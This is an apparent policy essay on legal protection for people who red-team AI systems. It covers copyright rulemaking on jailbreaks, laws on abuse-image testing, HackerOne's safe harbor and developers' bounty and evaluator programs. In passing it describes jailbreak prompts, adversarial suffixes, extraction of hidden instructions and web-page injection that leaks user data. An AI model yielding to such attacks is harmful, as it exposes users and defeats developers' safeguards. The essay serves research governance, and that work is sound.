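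In October 2024, Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, recommended against the proposed exemption in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). She called the research valuable and thought it probably did not infringe copyright, but she opposed the exemption because she believed Section 1201 was not what hindered the research. The Librarian of Congress adopted her recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

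Her main reason was that developers control the hosted systems and can exclude people regardless of copyright law. To support this, she quoted a statement by Longpre and colleagues that legal safe harbors do not prevent account suspensions. They had written it to explain why researchers need a technical safe harbor, but it also helped show that a copyright exemption would not solve the researchers' problem.

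She also doubted that the research involved circumvention at all, and took the supposed access controls in turn:

- **Accounts.** Hacking a login system could violate Section 1201. Opening a new account after a ban does not, because the researcher is using valid credentials, even if the terms of service forbid it.
- **Rate limits.** A limit on the number of requests asks users to hold back. It does not require them to supply a password or anything else to get in. Spacing out requests is closer to complying with the limit than to bypassing it.
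- **Safety guardrails.** Filters, hidden instructions and safety training do not require a user to supply anything special before the model will respond, and an almost endless variety of prompts gets through.

Perlmutter reasoned that even if guardrails did count as access controls, a jailbreak prompt would probably not circumvent them, because the system processes it like any other prompt. The prompt may defeat the guardrail's purpose, but it does not disable or remove the guardrail, and any penalty comes from the developer's terms of service. She thought adversarial suffixes, strings of seemingly random text that make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, most resembled traditional circumvention, but she doubted that even these qualified.

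This reasoning suggests that Section 1201 does not apply to the phishing researcher's role-play prompts, although it would still apply to someone who decrypts an app. Perlmutter even worried that granting an exemption might wrongly imply that jailbreaking without one was illegal. But she was ruling on what she called a thin record, and a court could disagree. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Register in these proceedings, had already disagreed. It supported an exemption and argued that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions would count as circumvention.

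Perlmutter was also unconvinced that fear of Section 1201 had stopped anyone from doing research. The U.S. Copyright Office found no specific example of deterred research in Longpre and colleagues' paper. Southen had finished his project, and there was no indication that Midjourney had threatened him with a Section 1201 claim. The petitioners had the burden of proof, though the lack of examples does not disprove a chilling effect. They can try again in the next round of exemptions, but Perlmutter signaled that she would be reluctant to authorize circumvention on other companies' servers, partly because of the risk of abuse and the cost of running large numbers of prompts.

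### What no developer can waive

A developer can give up its own legal claims but cannot permit a crime. Longpre and colleagues state that their legal safe harbor covers only civil liability. They recommend that governments issue guidance and, where appropriate, create their own safe harbors for testing that may produce illegal content.

The hardest case is sexual images of children. A tester who shows that a model can generate them may have committed a serious offense by doing so. Removing the relevant pictures from the training data may not stop a model from generating such images. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports preliminary results from Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University. After her team filtered out about 94 percent of the training data for a concept such as children, the model could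 still combine it with another concept in a harmless test image of a child wearing glasses.

As of September 2025, the United States had no federal protection for companies or researchers who ran such tests. Mithani reports that Arkansas had exempted adversarial testing from its own law, but the exemption did not protect testers from federal charges. An engineer at Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology, said his organization would do more testing if it knew which parts were legally risky. Its engineers had to wait for feedback from partners with permission to handle the material.

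Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbor. The Justice Department could also promise not to prosecute, as it did for security research in 2022, but a later administration could withdraw that promise. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks state legislatures to pass good-faith safe harbors, which would leave the federal risk in place.

The fear of impostors is greater here than for ordinary jailbreaks. Pfefferkorn suggested limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors for this reason. That would make it easier for developers to test their own models but exclude the independent researchers whom Longpre and colleagues set out to protect.

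Britain has chosen to authorize testers in advance. In November 2025 the Home Office minister Lord Hanson acknowledged in his *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that existing law blocked companies from testing whether AI could produce child sex abuse imagery, or exposed them to significant legal risk. The government proposed a defense for testers whom the Secretary of State has authorized. The defense also covers testing for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that technology companies and child safety charities would be able to test.

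Parliament included the power in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, but the Act does not authorize anyone directly. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* explains that the Secretary of State must first make regulations, and that Parliament must approve them in draft. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says the power could also let organizations possess AI models that offenders have adapted to produce abuse images, in order to study what those models can do.

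Making, possessing or supplying such a model in England and Wales will otherwise be a crime under section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, with a maximum sentence of five years. The section did not take effect when the Act became law. A researcher without authorization could argue that she had the model to prevent or detect crime, but she would have to prove it. If she also generated an image, she could be charged separately under older law. A developer's safe harbor would not be a defense to either charge.

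## What platforms and AI developers have adopted

In January 2024, after reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor beyond security to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues noted that the new wording left some doubt about which activities it protected. "Academic", for example, could cover a university researcher who tests whether a chatbot will write phishing emails but exclude Reid Southen, the film artist whom Midjourney banned for testing its image generator.

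A promise from one developer also gives little protection to a researcher who finds a flaw affecting several. The same jailbreak often works on models from different companies, each with its own terms and reporting process.

### One report for many developers

In March 2025, 34 authors, including people from HackerOne, Bugcrowd, Google and Microsoft, published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. According to Longpre and Appel's summary, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, the paper offers legal language for developers to adopt. A company would promise not to take legal action against a researcher unless it had evidence that the researcher had broken its rules for testers. The company would therefore have to produce evidence first, whereas under the 2024 proposal a researcher had to justify any conduct the company questioned. But Longpre and Appel give no threshold for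 that evidence, and a company that wanted to sue could probably find some.

The paper also proposes a standard flaw report, in which a researcher would identify the system, describe the flaw, explain how to reproduce it and name the policy it violates. For a flaw in a model's answers, she would also measure how often the bad answer appears, since a chatbot may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to the affected developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies, and later to the public. For sensitive flaws, the center would decide how long to delay publication.

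In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present a working system for much of this. They first surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the system stops the report and directs the researcher to the proper authorities, because even submitting the evidence could be a crime. Otherwise, the researcher fills in as few as six required fields. She can download the finished report without giving her name, or send it to any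 of dozens of developers, agencies and databases at once.

Reporting anonymously could help a researcher who is afraid of losing her account, although the developer may still be able to match her prompts to it. She should keep a copy of the report in case she later relies on a safe harbor that requires proof that she sent one. FLARE-AI does not give anyone permission to test. The paper acknowledges open questions about liability and safe harbor, and it leaves for future work whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

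### HackerOne's statement for AI research

HackerOne launched its AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20, 2026. Ilona Cohen, its chief legal and policy officer, said the Justice Department's 2022 policy had given security researchers clarity but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI and wrote a standard for companies in the meantime.

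HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* follows the structure of the company's Gold Standard statement for security research, but several changes affect who gets protection.

| | Security statement | AI statement |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of access | "Solely" good-faith testing or correction | Good-faith testing, evaluation or correction |
| What the researcher looks for | A security flaw or vulnerability | A potential flaw, vulnerability or "unintended outcome" |
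| Whose safety the results must primarily promote | The class of products or services tested, or its users | The AI system tested, or its users |
| Timing | Research done while the program is active | Research reported to the company while the program is active |
| How a company adopts it | On by default for new programs | The company must select it |

"Unintended outcome" is the most important addition because the phishing researcher no longer has to argue that a chatbot's willingness to write a scam is a security vulnerability. Dropping "solely" also helps her, since most researchers have more than one motive, such as making chatbots safer and finishing a doctorate.

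The reporting condition makes the researcher's position less certain. The statement opens by declaring good-faith AI research "authorized activity", without mentioning a report. But the company's promises to waive its terms, take no legal action and confirm her good faith to others apply only to research that she reports while the program is active. Read literally, the statement gives her permission under anti-hacking law from the start but leaves her exposed to a contract claim until she reports. The early permission helps her because, under *Sullivan*, authorization must exist when she runs her tests.

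Suppose a researcher tests a company's chatbot and it refuses all her requests. Even though she has found no flaw, she should send the company her results, because otherwise she may not get the waiver. If the company closes its program while she is still analyzing her data, her earlier tests could lose protection too. HackerOne warns in its guidance that tying protection to terms a researcher accepts when she submits a report can create uncertainty about her earlier work, but HackerOne's own reporting condition creates much the same problem.

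The AI statement is also narrower about who should benefit, because it requires research to primarily promote the safety of the system tested or its users, while security research qualifies if it promotes the safety of a whole class of products. This is an odd choice because a flaw in one AI model often appears in others. A researcher who tests one chatbot mainly to learn about a weakness common to all chatbots fits the older security research definition better.

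HackerOne's statement lists conduct that may not count as good faith, such as withholding findings until the company pays. It also lists reverse engineering, training or otherwise duplicating an AI system "to create a competing product or service". A researcher who builds a small imitation of a model to test how easily someone could steal it should be safe, because she has no product. The statement does not define competition, so it is less clear whether it would protect a university group that releases its imitation for anyone to use.

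Like disclose.io's clause, the statement waives conflicting terms but does not promise to keep accounts open. The model clauses Longpre and colleagues drafted in 2024 went much further. Under them, a developer would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize researchers' accounts, would reinstate any it had wrongly restricted, and would not limit research because the results might hurt the company.

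HackerOne also tells its customers that adopting the statement does not change what their programs cover. A company could display the AI safe harbor badge on a program that lists none of its chatbots.

### Harm to people who are not users

Southen's work tests the limits of the definition. Would HackerOne's statement have protected him if Midjourney had adopted it?

The copied film frames were probably an unintended outcome if Midjourney did not want its model to reproduce films. It is less clear whose safety his findings promoted. The people most directly harmed were filmmakers and artists, but the definition refers only to promoting the safety of the AI system and "those who use such AI system". It mentions "individuals or the public" only when requiring that the research avoid harming them.

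Southen could reply that his findings protected users as well, because someone who unknowingly publishes a copied frame could face a copyright claim. He could also argue that a system that harms outsiders is not safe. Midjourney would answer that copyright infringement is an economic harm, and that he used his results primarily to defend artists. Both readings are plausible, so he could not have relied on the statement with much confidence. He would also have had to report his findings to Midjourney, which could still have closed his accounts even if he had met every condition.

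The same gap affects other kinds of research. Victims of a phishing email may never have used the chatbot that wrote it, a person in a fake nude image may never have opened the image generator, and job applicants do not operate the software that ranks them. The limit to users comes from the federal definition of security research. It does less damage in that field because the people whose data is at risk are often customers of the service. Extending the definition to people affected by a system would close most of the gap.

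### Who has adopted it, and what developers accept

HackerOne (2026) listed Anthropic among its customers when it launched the statement, but named no company that had adopted it. Each customer's program has to opt in, and researchers can check the program's page for the badge. OpenAI runs its bounties on Bugcrowd, a rival platform, so it would have to copy the text or write its own.

The best evidence on the wider industry comes from Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They took 264 AI companies from lists by the market research firm Gartner and searched for each one's disclosure policy. They found 168 documents and analyzed in detail those of the 48 companies that mentioned AI flaws. They also compared archived versions to see how the policies changed up to August 2025.

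Of the 264 companies in the study, only 17 percent specified which AI issues they accept. Another 44 percent took reports but did not mention AI, and the study classed the remaining 39 percent as restrictive. The restrictive group includes 96 companies that had no way to report a flaw, so most companies in it had not specifically rejected AI research.

Policies that mentioned AI were much more likely to have a safe-harbor section than other policies (67 percent against 18 percent). But the researchers identified these sections by their headings, so the figure does not measure how many of the promises cover a model's behavior. The types of reports that companies accept are a better indication of their priorities. Nine policies accepted reports of improper access to data and none excluded them, while three accepted jailbreaks and eight excluded them. Google explained that a jailbreak only "impacts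 a user's own session" and that preventing all jailbreaks may be infeasible.

That reasoning makes sense for deciding which reports to pay for, but it is a weaker reason to withhold legal protection, because a test can be useful even if the company has no quick fix. Piao and colleagues also matched 320 public incidents to companies in their sample and found that most involved unsafe content, the area where disclosure policies are least consistent.

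The largest developers accept more than most, but each draws the line differently:

| Developer and text | Date | What it accepts | Main limit or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | March 2026 | Hijacked AI agents and other harmful actions by agents | Excludes ordinary jailbreaks |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks on biological risks | Selected applicants only, under a non-disclosure agreement |
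| Anthropic, disclosure policy | As quoted in January 2026 | Good-faith testing for reportable vulnerabilities | Testers do only what they need to prove the flaw, and coordinate publication |
| Google, AI bounty | As described in June 2026 | Three of four kinds of prompt attack | Content violations go to other channels |
| Meta, bounty terms | 2025 | AI flaws, as a distinct kind of report | Excludes results that testers cannot consistently reproduce |
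| Microsoft, bounty terms | 2025 | Inputs that cause highly unexpected outputs, among other AI flaws | Rates AI flaws on a separate severity scale |

OpenAI's policies show how hard it can be to tell what is allowed. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, updated in November 2025, welcomes hackers "acting in good faith" but contains no promise not to sue. It refers researchers to the bug bounty program's rules. OpenAI's separate policy on cataloging vulnerabilities excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations and sends researchers to other channels.

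OpenAI (2026) opened one such channel, the Safety Bug Bounty, for flaws that cause harm without being security vulnerabilities. For example, a researcher can report text on a web page that tricks someone's AI agent into leaking private information, if the attack works at least half the time. The program would probably exclude the phishing study as a general bypass of content rules. OpenAI may accept other flaws case by case, but only if they create a direct path to "user harm" and the company can take specific steps to fix them. Like HackerOne's definition, that wording doesn't make clear whether it covers non-users.

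According to SecurityWeek, the safety program follows the rules of OpenAI's security bounty, with several additions. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that when the security bounty launched, those rules required researchers to keep a flaw confidential until OpenAI authorized its release, which the company aimed to do within 90 days. Anthropic's terms restrict publication less. The company asks researchers not to reveal a vulnerability without notice, but CyberScoop quotes it as saying it fully supports their right to disclose what they find and wants only to coordinate the timing.

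### Choosing the evaluators

Developers are more willing to allow difficult tests when they choose the testers. Jailbreaks are out of scope for OpenAI's public safety program, but its Bio Bounty offers accepted applicants $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats the company's biology safeguards (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants must give their affiliation and experience and sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI also has a network of outside red teamers whom it vets and hires for particular tasks, some for only five to ten hours a year.

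In September 2026, OpenAI published principles for more ambitious outside review. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that assessors would examine the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is managing the risks of an activity. They would check whether the evidence is sound and whether staff followed the stated conditions. They would also try to jailbreak the safeguards, with partial knowledge of how they work. OpenAI would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

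Anthropic went further the following month and began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. The company argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators who can see that information and publish their conclusions. It says they need to be independent of the company and have expertise in testing frontier models, including how such tests can go wrong.

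These are good reasons for selecting people who will see confidential information, but not for requiring the same approval of a researcher who uses only an ordinary account. She sees what any customer can see, and the developer can judge her by what she does with it.

METR's publication terms are better than anything in the standard safe-harbor texts. Sizov (2026) reports in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

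Anthropic still decides who gets access. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether the company's approach will create meaningful oversight. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports wider doubts about the science of these evaluations and the field's independence. Funding is one reason for concern. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better.

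Open permission and selected access help researchers find different things. Selected access lets METR examine internal records that other outsiders will never see. Southen found a problem by looking for something that mattered to his profession, and a developer would have had little reason to select him. A developer that offers only selected access will probably miss discoveries like his.

### What public rules add

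The clearest public commitment to protect AI evaluators is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to give independent external evaluators access to their most capable models. They also agree not to retaliate against those evaluators for testing models and publishing the results, whether through legal action or technical measures such as suspending their accounts. Evaluators must meet conditions similar to those in the security templates, such as not misusing personal data and following the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

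The code is voluntary and applies to the most powerful models. It lets developers publish criteria for choosing evaluators, so it is uncertain whether someone who simply opens an account and starts testing would qualify.

Mandatory rules mostly concern reporting. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but it does not give outsiders permission to look for flaws before an incident happens. In the United States, Anthropic and other companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, according to Anthropic, they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. This pledge does not stop a company from suing or suspending anyone it has not chosen as an evaluator.
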